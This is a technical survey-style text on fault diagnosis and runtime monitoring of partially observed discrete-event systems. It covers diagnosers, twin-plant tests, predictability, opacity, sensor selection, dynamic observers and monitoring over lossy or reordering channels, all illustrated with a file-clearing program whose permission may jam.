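| locked (the initial state) | *ask* (go to waiting) |
| waiting | *approve* (go to unlocked) |
| unlocked | *delete* (go to locked), *jam* (hidden, go to jammed) |
| jammed | *delete* (stay jammed) |

After a *jam*, the program deletes files endlessly. The first *delete* looks normal, because an *approve* came just before it. The second *delete* proves that the permission jammed, because a working program always asks between two deletions.

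Formally, the model is diagnosable if there is a number D such that, for every prefix u that ends with the fault and every continuation v of at least D events, every allowed prefix with the same record as uv contains the fault. The same D must work for every u and v. In this model, D = 2.

Suppose we add one edge, so that a jammed program may also *ask*, which clears the jam and takes it to "waiting". The program can then produce *ask*, *approve*, *jam*, *delete*, *ask*, *approve*, *delete* and so on, without ever jamming again. A program that never jammed could leave the same record, so no D is large enough and the model is not diagnosable. The monitor can still detect some jams, because two deletions in a row still prove a jam, but whether it detects a particular one now depends on what the program does next.

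### The diagnoser

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by building a diagnoser, a deterministic automaton that reads the visible events and keeps a belief state. The belief state is the set of states the model could be in, each labeled with whether the fault has happened. A state of the diagnoser is normal if all its labels are "no fault", faulty if all are "fault", and uncertain if it contains both.

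For the model without the extra edge, the diagnoser works as follows. Each row gives the possibilities immediately after the last visible event.

| Record | Possible states | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| *ask* | waiting (no fault) | normal |
| *ask*, *approve* | unlocked (no fault) | normal |
| *ask*, *approve*, *delete* | locked (no fault), jammed (fault) | uncertain |
| *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, *ask* | waiting (no fault) | normal |
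| *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete* | jammed (fault) | faulty |

With the extra edge, the second *ask* no longer clears up the uncertainty, because the program is in "waiting" whether or not it jammed on the way there. If the program continues with *approve*, *delete*, *ask*, the diagnoser returns to the same uncertain state, and this cycle can repeat forever.

Such a cycle makes a model undiagnosable if a faulty run and a fault-free run can both follow it forever. A cycle of uncertain states is not enough by itself, because the suspected fault may be a new one on each round, with later events always ruling out the earlier one.

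The diagnoser also serves as the runtime monitor, but it can be very large. A model with n states has 2n combinations of state and label. Each belief state is a set of these combinations, so there can be up to 2²ⁿ belief states, or about a trillion for a model with 20 states. A monitor needs only the belief states it reaches, but a test for diagnosability has to cover every record the system could produce.

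### Two copies of the model

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, replaced the exponential test with a polynomial one. Their idea was to search for two runs that look alike instead of tracking all possible runs at once. The search uses two copies of the model, often called a twin plant:

1. Start both copies in the initial state.
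2. Let the copies take visible events only together, so that their records stay identical.
3. Let each copy take hidden events by itself, but never let the second copy take the fault.
4. Look for a cycle that the two copies can reach after the first has taken the fault.

If there is such a cycle, a faulty run and a fault-free run can look alike forever. With the extra edge in the model, the search finds one:

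| Event | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| *ask* | waiting | waiting |
| *approve* | unlocked | unlocked |
| *jam* (first copy only) | jammed | unlocked |
| *delete* | jammed | locked |
| *ask* | waiting | waiting |
| *approve* | unlocked | unlocked |
| *delete* | locked | locked |
| *ask* | waiting | waiting |

The last three events form the cycle. Without the extra edge, the search stops after the first *delete*, because the jammed copy can then only *delete* and the locked copy can only *ask*. The two records must therefore differ at the next event.

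*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) points out that the number of pairs is only quadratic in the size of the model. With a flag for whether the first copy has taken the fault, a model with 20 states has at most 800 pairs. The search can be this small because two runs are enough to refute diagnosability. Two runs are not enough to refute opacity, a confidentiality property that requires the observer *never* to be certain that a secret event has happened. A single record that reveals the secret refutes opacity, but recognizing that record requires checking every run that fits it. Bollig's notes prove that deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely.

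The pairs also explain the bound D. If two runs look alike for more events than there are pairs, some pair occurs twice, and the runs can repeat the events between those two occurrences forever and still look alike. So in a finite model where every infinite path counts as a run, if a fault is always detected eventually, it is always detected within a fixed number of events.

That reasoning fails for models with fairness conditions. Suppose we keep the extra edge but require that after a *jam* the program eventually deletes twice in a row. Every jam is then eventually detected, but the program may first go through any number of normal-looking rounds. Bollig calls this unbounded diagnosability and notes that it offers a weaker guarantee at runtime. The owner knows that the alarm will come, but not how many files the program may delete first.

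### Systems that halt or fall silent

The early tests relied on the assumptions that some event is always possible in the model and that no run contains an endless series of hidden events. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) credits Franck Cassez and Stavros Tripakis with removing both assumptions in 2008, using a version of the two-copy search that also tracks which copy takes each hidden event.

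These assumptions are easy to overlook. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) corrects a well-known 2011 algorithm whose inventors believed it needed neither. They had also suggested adding an endless hidden loop wherever the system can halt, but Zhang shows that this can change whether the system is diagnosable.

Suppose the file-clearing program crashes as soon as its permission jams. No events follow the *jam*, so no continuation has D events, and the model is trivially diagnosable. If we add a hidden loop after the crash, the faulty run continues forever without adding anything to the record *ask*, *approve*. A working program could have left the same record, so the model is now undiagnosable. If a halted program instead emits visible *other* events, as a monitor with a timer might record them, the first *other* reveals the crash. An engineer should choose between these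 models deliberately, because the choice determines whether the monitor is assumed to detect that events have stopped.

Concurrency raises a similar difficulty, because the limit D counts the events of all components. A clock that ticks often can reach that limit before the faulty component takes another step. *What Topology tells us about Diagnosability in Partial Order Semantics* therefore examines what "time after the fault" should mean when independent events have no fixed order.

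### Announcing a fault before it happens

A diagnosis may come too late if the fault does its damage at once, so Sahika Genc and Stéphane Lafortune studied when an observer can be certain of a fault before it happens. In their 2009 definition, a fault is predictable if there is a number n such that every prefix ending with the fault has a fault-free prefix t at which an alarm is justified. An alarm is justified at t if, after any fault-free prefix with the same record as t, every continuation of at least n events contains the fault.

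In *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, Cassez and Grastien (2013) prove that a simpler condition is equivalent. A fault is predictable if and only if, whenever it could be the next event, the record so far rules out every run that stays fault-free forever. If the record still fits such a run, an alarm at that moment might be false.

The model without the extra edge is diagnosable but not predictable. After *ask*, *approve*, the permission may jam at any moment, but the program may also work correctly for the rest of its run. An observer cannot distinguish the two cases until the damage begins.

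Now suppose that the permission jams if and only if the owner approves the same request twice. An observer who sees the second *approve* can then predict the *jam*. A fault is predictable only if it becomes inevitable before it happens and an observer can tell this from the record.

Miao, Jančar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems* that, by Genc and Lafortune's work, every predictable fault is also diagnosable. Once the observer knows that the fault must happen within n events, it can diagnose the fault by waiting until n events have passed.

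The test for predictability again uses two copies of the model. One runs to a state in which the fault can come next, while the other stays in states from which a run can avoid the fault forever. If both can do this while producing the same record, the fault is unpredictable. Cassez and Grastien's version takes quadratic time and also computes the largest guaranteed number of steps of warning before the fault.

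In a timed system, a monitor can also predict a fault from the absence of events. In one of Cassez and Grastien's examples, a healthy system makes a hidden move before time 1 and then produces a visible event within one more time unit. If the system stays in its initial state, the fault occurs between times 6 and 8. So if no event has appeared by time 2, the fault is certain and at least 4 time units away. A monitor that can check only every 0.6 time units can first detect this at time 2.4, which guarantees 3.6 time units of warning. For timed automata in general, checking predictability is PSPACE-complete.

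Requiring a warning before every fault is often too strict, since few systems have sensors everywhere. Miao and colleagues study a weaker property, which holds if at least one occurrence of the fault can be predicted with certainty. In their example, a fault is certain after the visible event a, but may or may not follow b. Checking the weaker property is harder, and is PSPACE-complete, because the test has to find a record for which every matching run that is still fault-free leads to the fault. The weaker property also doesn't guarantee diagnosability, since a system may allow a warning for one occurrence of a fault and leave another undetectable even after it happens.

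### Patterns and temporal requirements

Often a fault is a sequence of events, none of which is a fault by itself. The file-clearing program might be allowed to *ask* and to *delete*, but not to *delete* after three refusals. Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, in *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, describe such patterns with finite automata and check whether an observer can predict that the system will complete one. The check takes time polynomial in the number of system states, and they use a diagnoser to follow the pattern at runtime.

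Running a pattern's automaton alongside the model reduces the pattern to a single fault. Each combined state shows how much of the pattern has happened, and completing the pattern counts as the fault. The same tests apply, although the combined model is larger.

Shengbing Jiang and Ratnesh Kumar extended diagnosis to requirements in LTL, where the "fault" is a violation of the formula. Once a single fault such as a *jam* has happened, every continuation contains it, but some violations of an LTL formula never show in a finite prefix, such as the single neglected *ask* under the two-asks assumption. Even an observer that sees every event cannot diagnose such a violation. Jiang and Kumar therefore also require prediagnosability, which means that the formula is a safety requirement relative to the model.

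### Writing down what the observer knows

Temporal epistemic logic expresses all these properties in one language. It adds to LTL an operator K, for "the observer knows". K φ holds at a point in a run if φ holds at the corresponding point of every allowed run that fits the record. Let O f mean that the fault f has happened at some point so far. In Bollig's notes, where hidden events still count as steps, the main properties become short formulas:

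| Property | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| diagnosable within D steps | G(f → Xᴰ K O f) | D steps after any fault, the observer knows that one has happened |
| diagnosable without a bound | G(f → F K O f) | after any fault, the observer eventually knows |
| opaque | G ¬K O f | the observer never knows |

Here Xᴰ means "D steps later". Bollig offers several candidate formulas for predictability. A strict one requires the observer to know D steps ahead exactly when the fault will happen. A looser one, G(Xᴰ f → K F f), requires the observer to know only that a fault will happen. The looser version may be enough for an operator who needs to shut down a machine safely, but not for one who has to time a countermeasure.

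*Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) uses this logic to design the components that raise alarms in satellites and space rovers. An engineer specifies which alarms are needed, and the logic gives each alarm a precise meaning. The engineer can then check the specification, verify that an existing component meets it, or generate a component that is correct by construction. Bozzano and colleagues applied the approach to an industrial aerospace case. In practice, it is more useful than a bare test because it distinguishes a specification that no component could meet with the available sensors from a component that fails to use the information the sensors provide.

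The definition of diagnosability promises no final verdict on a fault-free run, since a fault may always come later. But Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable within D steps exactly when, at each step after the first D of every fault-free run, the observer knows that no fault had happened by D steps earlier. Diagnosability implies this because, if the observer could not rule out such an old fault, some run with the same record would contain one. That record would then prove a fault, which is impossible because the actual run has none.

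The equivalence no longer holds when there are several observers who cannot share their records. Suppose one of two warning lights flashes after a fault, and each of two observers sees a different light. Whoever sees a flash knows about the fault. But an observer who sees no flash can never rule out a fault, because the other light may have flashed. If instead one of the lights flashes at the start only when there is no fault, one observer can always rule out a fault, but neither can ever be certain that one has occurred. Zhang notes that checking whether every fault will be detected by at least one observer is PSPACE-hard, contrary to the polynomial bound claimed in 2011.

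### How diagnosability differs from monitorability

The two notions can be compared on the requirement that no fault ever happens. Bollig adapts monitorability to hidden events by applying it to records, so that every possible record must have a possible extension that settles whether the requirement holds.

For this requirement, diagnosability implies monitorability. If no run that fits a given record ever contains a fault, the verdict is already "satisfied". Otherwise, some run that fits the record contains a fault. Once that run has continued for D events after the fault, past the end of the given record if necessary, its record proves a violation.

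The converse fails for the model with the extra edge. Whatever has happened so far, the program may go on to jam and delete twice in a row, so a verdict always remains possible and the requirement is monitorable. But the requirement is not diagnosable, because a jam that the program clears by asking may never be detected. Diagnosability requires every continuation of a faulty run to reveal the fault within the bound, whereas monitorability requires only one revealing continuation.

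A requirement can be monitorable even when no fault is ever detectable. Suppose a program can jam only at the start. A jammed program emits *other* forever, while a working one can emit any number of *other* events and may at some point emit *ask*. The requirement is monitorable because, after any number of *other* events, an *ask* would prove that there was no jam. But only a working program can produce that *ask*, so the monitor stays undecided on every faulty run.

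Bauer and Pinchinat (2008), in *A topological perspective on diagnosis*, trace the existence of a diagnoser to two properties of the set of faulty runs. The set is *open* if every faulty run has a finite prefix whose continuations are all faulty. It is *saturated* if no faulty run leaves the same infinite record as a fault-free run. When the fault is a single event, openness holds automatically because no continuation can undo the fault, and the two-copy test checks saturation. Bauer and Pinchinat prove that checking saturation is PSPACE-complete for faulty sets described by automata on infinite sequences. The single-event case is easier because deleting the fault from the model gives a description of the fault-free runs, whereas the complement of a more general set may need an exponentially larger automaton.

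Together, the two properties guarantee detection only in models without fairness conditions. Suppose a jammed program emits *other* forever, while a fairness condition forces a working program to emit *ask* eventually. Their infinite records always differ, so the set of faulty runs is saturated. But after any finite number of *other* events, the program may still be a working one that has not yet emitted *ask*, so the monitor can never report the jam.

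The same topological terms allow an exact comparison with monitorability. The boundary of "no fault ever happens" is the set of runs on which the verdict stays undecided forever. As before, the requirement is monitorable if no record confines the system to the boundary. Every fault is eventually detected if no run in the boundary is faulty, and diagnosability adds the fixed limit on the delay. Diagnosability is therefore the counterpart, for hidden events, of safety relative to an assumption, because it requires violations to be caught and not just that some verdict remain possible.

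Four versions of the file-clearing program separate the notions:

| Behavior of the permission | Predictable | Diagnosable | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| jams only after a double *approve*, and then always | yes | yes | yes |
| may jam after any *approve*; the program then only deletes | no | yes | yes |
| may jam after any *approve*; the program then deletes or asks | no | no | yes |
| may jam after any *approve*, but expires at the next *delete* as usual | no | no | no |

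In the last version, the visible behavior is always *ask*, *approve*, *delete*, whether or not the permission jams, so the fault is also opaque.

Diagnosability, like relative safety and for the same reason, still holds when the assumption is strengthened, so an engineer can run the two-copy test on an over-approximation of the system. If the over-approximation is diagnosable within D events, so is the real system. Predictability carries over too, but monitorability does not, as the polite program showed. If the over-approximation fails the test, the real system may still be diagnosable, because it may be unable to produce one of the faulty and fault-free runs that look alike.

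A model that omits real behavior can wrongly pass the test. If the model lacks the edge that lets a jammed program *ask*, the test result implies that an alarm will come within two events of every jam, which is false if the real program can ask after a jam.

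## Choosing which events to observe

The tests for diagnosability and predictability take the set of visible events as given. In practice, an engineer has some choice over which events to observe, and observing each kind requires buying and powering a sensor or running extra code whenever the event happens. Given a model, a requirement and a cost for each kind of event, the problem is to find a set of events that has the lowest total cost and is still sufficient for monitoring the requirement.

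Suppose the file-clearing program locks each file before deleting it. This adds a fifth kind of event, *lock*, to the model. Every *delete* comes directly after a *lock*, every *lock* is directly followed by a *delete*, and events can otherwise occur in any order. The monitor has to report every violation of the permission rule (no *delete* before an *approve*) by the time it happens. Observing *approve* costs 2 and observing *lock* costs 1. Observing *delete* costs 5 because the monitor would have to intercept calls to the file system.

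| Observed events | Cost | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *approve*, *delete* | 7 | yes | a violation shows as a *delete* with no *approve* before it |
| *approve*, *lock* | 3 | yes | after a *lock* with no earlier *approve*, a forbidden *delete* must come next |
| *lock*, *delete* | 6 | no | an *approve* may have happened unseen |
| *approve* | 2 | no | a *delete* may have happened unseen |

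Observing *ask* or *other* as well makes no difference, since neither shows whether the owner approved. So of the 32 possible sets, the 12 that contain *approve* and at least one of *lock* and *delete* are enough. The lowest cost among these 12 is 3.

That cheapest set depends on both halves of the rule about locks. If the program could lock a file and then not delete it, a *lock* would no longer prove that a *delete* follows, and the monitor would have to stay undecided. If the program could delete a file without locking it, the monitor would miss the deletion. It would not even give an out-of-model verdict, because it does not observe the *delete* that contradicts the model. The set that costs 7 detects violations whether or not the rule about locks is true. Reducing the cost of observation can therefore increase reliance on the model.

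### When observing more removes monitorability

Adding events to the observed set never makes the verdict on a given run less precise. Crossing out the added events turns the larger record into the smaller one, so every run that fits the larger record also fits the smaller one. If all the runs that fit the smaller record violate the requirement, so do all those that fit the larger. For the same reason, adding events preserves diagnosability and predictability. Opacity can be lost but not gained, because an observer who sees more never becomes less certain of a secret.

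Monitorability can be lost, as in the following example. Suppose the program begins every run with either *live* or *rehearse*. After *live*, it produces any sequence of *ask*, *approve* and *delete*. After *rehearse*, it produces any sequence of *ask* and *approve*. The requirement is that either *delete* eventually happens, or the run begins with *rehearse* and *approve* happens infinitely often.

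If the monitor cannot see the first event, every record without a *delete* might come from a live run, so it can be extended with a *delete*, which proves that the requirement holds. The requirement is therefore monitorable under Bollig's definition for records. If the monitor can see the first event and it is *rehearse*, the monitor knows that no *delete* can come. Whether the requirement holds then depends on whether *approve* happens infinitely often. The monitor cannot determine this from any finite record, so the requirement is no longer monitorable.

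Yet the monitor's verdicts have not changed on any run:

| Run | First event hidden | First event visible |
|---|---|---|
| *live*, with a *delete* | satisfied at the first *delete* | satisfied at the first *delete* |
| *live*, without a *delete* | undecided for ever | undecided for ever |
| *rehearse* | undecided for ever | undecided for ever |

If the first event is hidden during a rehearsal, the verdict still seems possible, although only a live run could produce it. Observing *rehearse* rules that verdict out, much as a stronger assumption can rule out the prefixes that made a requirement monitorable. This helps the operator, who can now switch the monitor off.

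This makes monitorability an awkward goal for choosing events. Here the full set of events fails and a smaller one passes, so one cannot test the full set first and give up if it fails. Bollig proves that monitorability is decidable for a given model and observed set. The procedure combines an automaton for the records that the system can produce with two others, which track whether the observer knows that the requirement holds and whether the observer knows that it fails. The requirement is monitorable if a final verdict is reachable from every reachable combined state. But this procedure tests one set at a time, and a failure does not show whether a smaller or larger set would pass. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a better way of choosing events for LTL monitors. The established methods come from fault diagnosis, where a larger set is always at least as good.

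### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Testing every set of events is practical with five kinds of event, which give 32 sets, but not with 50, which give about 10¹⁵. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that deciding whether any set of at most a given size keeps a system diagnosable is NP-complete. The two-copy test can check a proposed set quickly, but no known algorithm finds a smallest set in polynomial time in every case.

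*Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, by Cassez and Tripakis, gives a shorter proof that makes the difficulty easy to see. The proof starts from the problem of finding a clique of a given size in a graph, which is known to be NP-complete. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a clique is a group of points in which every two are joined.

1. Turn each point of the graph into a kind of event.
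2. Let the healthy system produce no events at all.
3. For every two points *a* and *b* that are *not* joined, add a faulty run that produces *a*, then *b*, then nothing more.

The monitor misses one of these faults only if both of its events are hidden. A group of events can therefore stay hidden exactly when every pair in it is joined, which makes the group a clique. The smallest set to observe leaves the largest clique hidden, so finding that set also finds the clique.

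It is much easier to find a set from which no event can be removed. One can start with all the events and try dropping each in turn, keeping an event only if the system stops being diagnosable without it. This takes one test per event, because an event that is indispensable in a larger set is still indispensable in a smaller one. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, call a set "optimal" in roughly this sense, but such a set may not have the lowest cost. In the file-clearing program, dropping *lock* first leaves *approve* and *delete*, which cost 7 together and are then both indispensable. Dropping the most expensive event first works here but can fail in other systems. If a fault can be detected from either one event that costs 5 or a combination of two that cost 4 each, this rule drops the first and keeps the other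 two, at a total cost of 8.

Finding a set that is provably close to the cheapest may also be hard. In a related problem, a controller has to observe enough to keep a system within its specification. According to *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006), this problem most likely has no polynomial-time algorithm that gives good approximations, though one special case does.

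The choice of events to observe can also depend on the deadline for the alarm. In an example from Cassez and Tripakis, a faulty run produces *a*, *b*, *a*, and a healthy run produces a single *a* or a single *b*. To report the fault within two steps, the monitor has to observe both kinds of event. If it can wait for a third step, observing *a* alone is enough, because only a faulty run contains two *a*s.

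A cheap sensor may detect two kinds of event without being able to tell them apart. Suppose a faulty run produces *a* and then *b*, while a healthy run produces either *a* or *b* but not both. Observing only one kind of event is not enough to detect the fault, but a sensor that gives the same signal for both is enough, because only the faulty run produces two signals. Cassez and Tripakis show that minimizing the number of different signals is again NP-complete, by a reduction from coloring a graph so that no two joined points have the same color.

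### Ruling out many sets at once

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a search can often avoid checking most of the sets. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability*, Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2012) developed two algorithms that find sufficient sets and rank them by cost, minimality and the delay before the alarm. They evaluated both algorithms on models from the aerospace industry.

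A symbolic search of this kind adds an on/off switch for each event to the two copies of the model. The copies have to agree only on events whose switch is on. The search then goes as follows:

1. Ask a model checker for any setting of the switches under which a faulty run and a fault-free run look alike.
2. If there is one, rule out that set of events and all its subsets, since observing less cannot separate the two runs.
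3. Repeat until the model checker finds no such pair. The sets that remain are exactly the sufficient ones.

The switches are ordinary variables of the model, so the model checker can analyze all the remaining sets together. In the file-clearing program, if the faults are violations of the permission rule and we consider only *approve*, *lock* and *delete*, there are eight sets. With *lock* and *delete* on, the runs that begin *approve*, *lock*, *delete* and *lock*, *delete* can leave the same record, although only the second breaks the rule. This pair rules out four sets: *lock* with *delete*, each of them alone, and the empty set. *Approve* alone is also ruled out, because a run that begins *lock*, *delete* can then look like one in which only *other* happens. These two pairs of runs eliminate five sets, and the remaining three are all sufficient.

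The search can also start from the lowest-cost set, which contains no events. With nothing observed, the model checker finds a pair of runs that *lock* or *delete* would separate, so any sufficient set must contain at least one of them. The lowest-cost candidate is now *lock*, with a cost of 1, but it fails on a pair that only *approve* would separate. The next candidate, *approve* with *lock*, passes, and no lower-cost set can be sufficient. This version needs good information about costs and stops at the first sufficient set it finds, whereas the symbolic search finds every minimal set.

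Later tests compared the two strategies on 1,504 problems, drawn from thirteen models with 15 to 491 observable variables. The models included an orbiter, a planetary rover and an electronic circuit. Each attempt had a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Search | Result sought | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| symbolic | all minimal sets | 1,224 |
| one set at a time | all minimal sets | 764 |
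| cheapest first, random costs from 1 to 8 | cheapest sets | 1,421 |
| cheapest first, equal costs | smallest sets | 1,181 |

The cheapest-first search did best when costs differed widely, because those differences guide the search. With equal costs, it may have to try every set of one event, then every set of two, and so on. This is quick if one sensor is enough, as in a model of the Cassini spacecraft. But in the circuit, the only solution needed 15 sensors, and the search often ran out of time or memory.

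A list of all sufficient sets is also useful when a sensor may fail. A minimal set is by definition no longer sufficient if it loses any member, but an engineer can search the full list for a set that remains sufficient after any single failure. The file-clearing program has no such set, because every sufficient set contains *approve*. Observing both *lock* and *delete* still protects against losing either one, at a total cost of 8 instead of 3.

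### Switching observation on and off

So far, the monitor observes the same events throughout the run. Cassez and Tripakis call this a static observer and compare it with a dynamic one, which chooses after each observation what to watch next.

Their example can be adapted to a program that clears a single file. A healthy program gets its *approve* before it produces *lock*, and a faulty one gets it afterwards. A static observer must watch for both events, since each happens once in either case and only their order reveals the fault. A dynamic observer can watch only for *lock* until it occurs, then switch to watching only for *approve*. If an *approve* then arrives, the program was faulty. The dynamic observer has one sensor on at a time, half as many as the static observer.

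To check a given dynamic observer, one combines it with the model, treats each event as hidden whenever the observer is not watching for it, and applies the usual test for diagnosability. This still takes polynomial time if the observer has finitely many states. Designing an observer is harder. Cassez and Tripakis treat it as a game between a player who chooses what to watch and an opponent who controls two copies of the system, one that may take the fault and one that may not:

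1. The first player chooses a set of events to watch.
2. The opponent moves either copy through any events outside that set, or moves both copies together through an event in the set.
3. After an event in the set, the first player chooses again, knowing only what the observer has recorded.

The opponent wins if the faulty copy takes a fixed number k of steps after the fault while the records still agree. If the first player starts by watching only for *approve*, the opponent can win. The faulty copy takes the fault and *lock* unseen, and then both copies take *approve* together. The faulty copy has no visible events left, and the healthy one can wait before its *lock*, so the records can agree indefinitely. If k is at least 2, the first player can win by watching for *lock* first and then switching to *approve*.

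The winning strategies are exactly the observers that detect every fault in time. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, describe how to collect them all in a single finite machine, the most permissive observer, which lists every safe choice after each possible history. They then look for the observer that watches the fewest events on average over a long run, in the worst case. They find it by solving a second game, in which one player tries to keep this average low by choosing from the list.

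The bound on the time needed to compute the guarantee grows exponentially with the size of the model and with k, and doubly exponentially with the number of kinds of event. The doubly exponential factor is 2³², or about 4 billion, for five kinds and 2⁶⁴ for six. Cassez and Tripakis suggest keeping only the minimal safe choices, because adding events to a safe choice keeps it safe. The method also needs the deadline k in advance, and in 2010 they had no solution for the version in which any finite delay is acceptable.

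Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* extends the most permissive observer to a wider class of properties, including predictability and opacity. For opacity, restricting which events to observe has a different purpose, because observing too much makes the property fail.

A monitor for a safety requirement can read fewer signals without such a game. *The Sensing Cost of Monitoring and Synthesis* (Almagor, Kuperberg and Kupferman, 2015) measures how many signals a monitor has to read in each of its states. In the paper's definition, a state senses a signal if at least one transition from that state depends on the signal's value. The paper proves that for safety requirements, a monitor based on the smallest deterministic automaton senses the least. The three-state monitor for the permission rule reads *approve* and *delete* in its first state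 and nothing after that, because both final verdicts are permanent. It cannot replace *delete* with *lock*, which takes less effort to observe, because that requires a model of the program.

### Removing instrumentation from software

In software, observing an event means adding code at every place in the program where the event can happen. Observation can therefore be switched on or off at each place, instead of for a whole kind of event. For example, the monitor may need to observe *delete* at one place in the code but not at another.

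Suppose the file-clearing program deletes files in two routines. The first always obtains an *approve* before it deletes anything. The second may run before or after the first and deletes files without obtaining one. A static analysis can show that a *delete* in the first routine never breaks the permission rule, so the code that reports it to the monitor can be removed. The code that reports the first routine's *approve* must stay, because without it the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the second routine deleted a file after a valid approval. An analysis may therefore remove monitoring code only if the monitor's verdict would be the same without it on every run of the program.

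Clara, a tool for Java programs, does this automatically. It takes a program with a monitor attached, looks for places where the monitored events cannot contribute to a violation, and leaves a "residual" monitor for the rest. In 68% of its test cases, the analysis proved that no place in the program could lead to a violation, so the program needed no monitor. In 65% of the cases where monitoring had slowed the program down, the analysis removed all the overhead.

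When too much monitoring code remains, Clara can divide it among copies of the program, so that each user runs a fast copy with only some of the monitoring points active. *Components, Features & Abstractions*, part of Clara's documentation, acknowledges that a single copy may then miss violations, but states that the copies together give the same coverage as one fully monitored program if every monitoring point is active for at least one user. This coverage is only of the code, so a violation that happens just once will go undetected if the relevant monitoring point is inactive in that copy.

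Violations can also go unnoticed if the static analysis overlooks code that the program loads while running, because it may then remove monitoring from a point that the loaded code makes dangerous. For instance, if the first routine's deletions are no longer monitored, a loaded module could call that routine's deletion code directly and delete files without permission, and the record would not show it.

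## Records with unmarked losses, alterations, repetitions or reordering

When a monitor can observe only some kinds of event, the kinds it misses are known. On an unreliable connection, any event may go missing or arrive changed, and the record may still look normal. Data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover reaches Earth out of order, and some messages arrive days late. Debugging hardware can drop events when too many happen at once.

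Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister's *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (2021) extends their 2019 conference paper on which requirements a monitor can still check when the connection may lose, alter, repeat or reorder events. They use the ordinary three-valued monitor, which reads the record as if it were the run. The engineer knows which kinds of fault the connection can cause, but the record doesn't show where a fault happened. The researchers ask whether the monitor would have given the same verdict if it had received the events exactly as the system sent them.

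### Four mutations

A mutation is a relation between what the system sent and what the monitor may receive, like the relation R between prefixes and records in the general scheme. Kauffman and colleagues define four mutations, each making a single change. Suppose the file-clearing program sends *ask*, *approve*, *delete*.

| Mutation | Change | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| loss | removes one event | *ask*, *delete* |
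| alteration ("corruption") | replaces one event with any event | *ask*, *other*, *delete* |
| repetition ("stutter") | repeats one event directly after itself | *ask*, *ask*, *approve*, *delete* |
| reordering ("out of order") | swaps two neighboring events | *ask*, *delete*, *approve* |

Mutations can be combined, and a connection can apply them repeatedly. If M is a mutation, Mᵏ relates a sequence to every sequence that up to k changes of kind M can produce from it. Enough losses, alterations and repetitions can turn any non-empty sequence into any other. Engineers who know more about their connection can define a narrower mutation, such as one for a protocol that may lose low-priority messages but always delivers the others.

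### Immunity and trustworthy verdicts

Let (u, r) be a pair in the mutation M, so that the monitor may receive r when the system sent u. Kauffman and colleagues define three notions:

- A requirement is *immune* to M if, for every such pair, the monitor's verdict on r is the same as its verdict on u.
- A verdict is *trustworthy* under M if, for every such pair, the monitor gives this verdict on r only if it would also give it on u.
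- A requirement is *monitorable over a channel with M* if it is monitorable in the ordinary sense and immune to M.

A requirement is immune exactly when all three verdicts, including "undecided", are trustworthy. If "undecided" is not trustworthy, the monitor may have missed the evidence for a final verdict.

The requirement that an *approve* eventually happens is immune to reordering, because the monitor reports satisfaction once the record contains an *approve*, and reordering neither adds nor removes events. The verdict may come late, since *approve*, *other* may arrive as *other*, *approve*, but Kauffman and colleagues disregard such delays.

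The requirement is not monitorable, however, over a channel that loses events. If the program sends *approve*, *other* and the *approve* is lost, the verdict is "undecided" when it should be "satisfied". Monitoring is still useful because losing events cannot create an *approve*, so a "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy. Kauffman and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition of monitorability could require only the two final verdicts to be trustworthy.

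The permission rule says that no *delete* happens before an *approve*. No verdict on this rule can be trusted when events may be lost from the record. Each row of the following table rules out one of the three verdicts.

| Sent | Received | Verdict on what was sent | Verdict on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *delete*, *approve* | *approve* | violated | satisfied |
| *approve*, *delete* | *delete* | satisfied | violated |
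| *approve* | nothing | satisfied | undecided |

Immunity also depends on the set of verdicts. With three verdicts, the rule that every *ask* is eventually followed by an *approve* is immune to everything, because its verdict is always "undecided". With four verdicts, it is not immune to reordering, which can turn *ask*, *approve* ("presumably satisfied") into *approve*, *ask* ("presumably violated"). Kauffman and colleagues use three-valued immunity in their definition of monitorability because only final verdicts matter there.

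### Why one fault is as bad as many

Kauffman and colleagues prove that a requirement immune to a single application of a mutation is immune to any number of applications. For example, a requirement that withstands the loss of one event also withstands the loss of ten.

Suppose that k changes turn the original u into the record r. Write the sequences along the way as

u = s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₖ = r.

A single change turns each sequence into the next. Immunity to a single change means that consecutive sequences from s₀ to sₖ get the same verdict, so u and r do too. The converse holds because Mᵏ includes all single changes.

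The theorem also holds for individual verdicts. If the verdict "satisfied" is trustworthy under one change, a monitor that gives this verdict on sₖ would also give it on sₖ₋₁, and so on back to s₀.

This is mostly bad news for engineers, because a guarantee that the connection loses at most one event in the whole run does not make a requirement immune if one lost event can change the verdict.

But the proof assumes that the system could have sent any sequence. It needs this assumption to conclude that s₁ and s₂ get the same verdict, because s₁ already contains a fault. If an assumption about the system or redundancy in the messages rules out s₁ as an original, the argument fails and the number of faults can matter. In the earlier example where an *approve* only comes directly after an *ask*, a record that begins with *delete* proves a violation if at most one event can go missing, but not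 if two can, because the program may have sent *ask*, *approve*, *delete*.

### Which requirements withstand which fault

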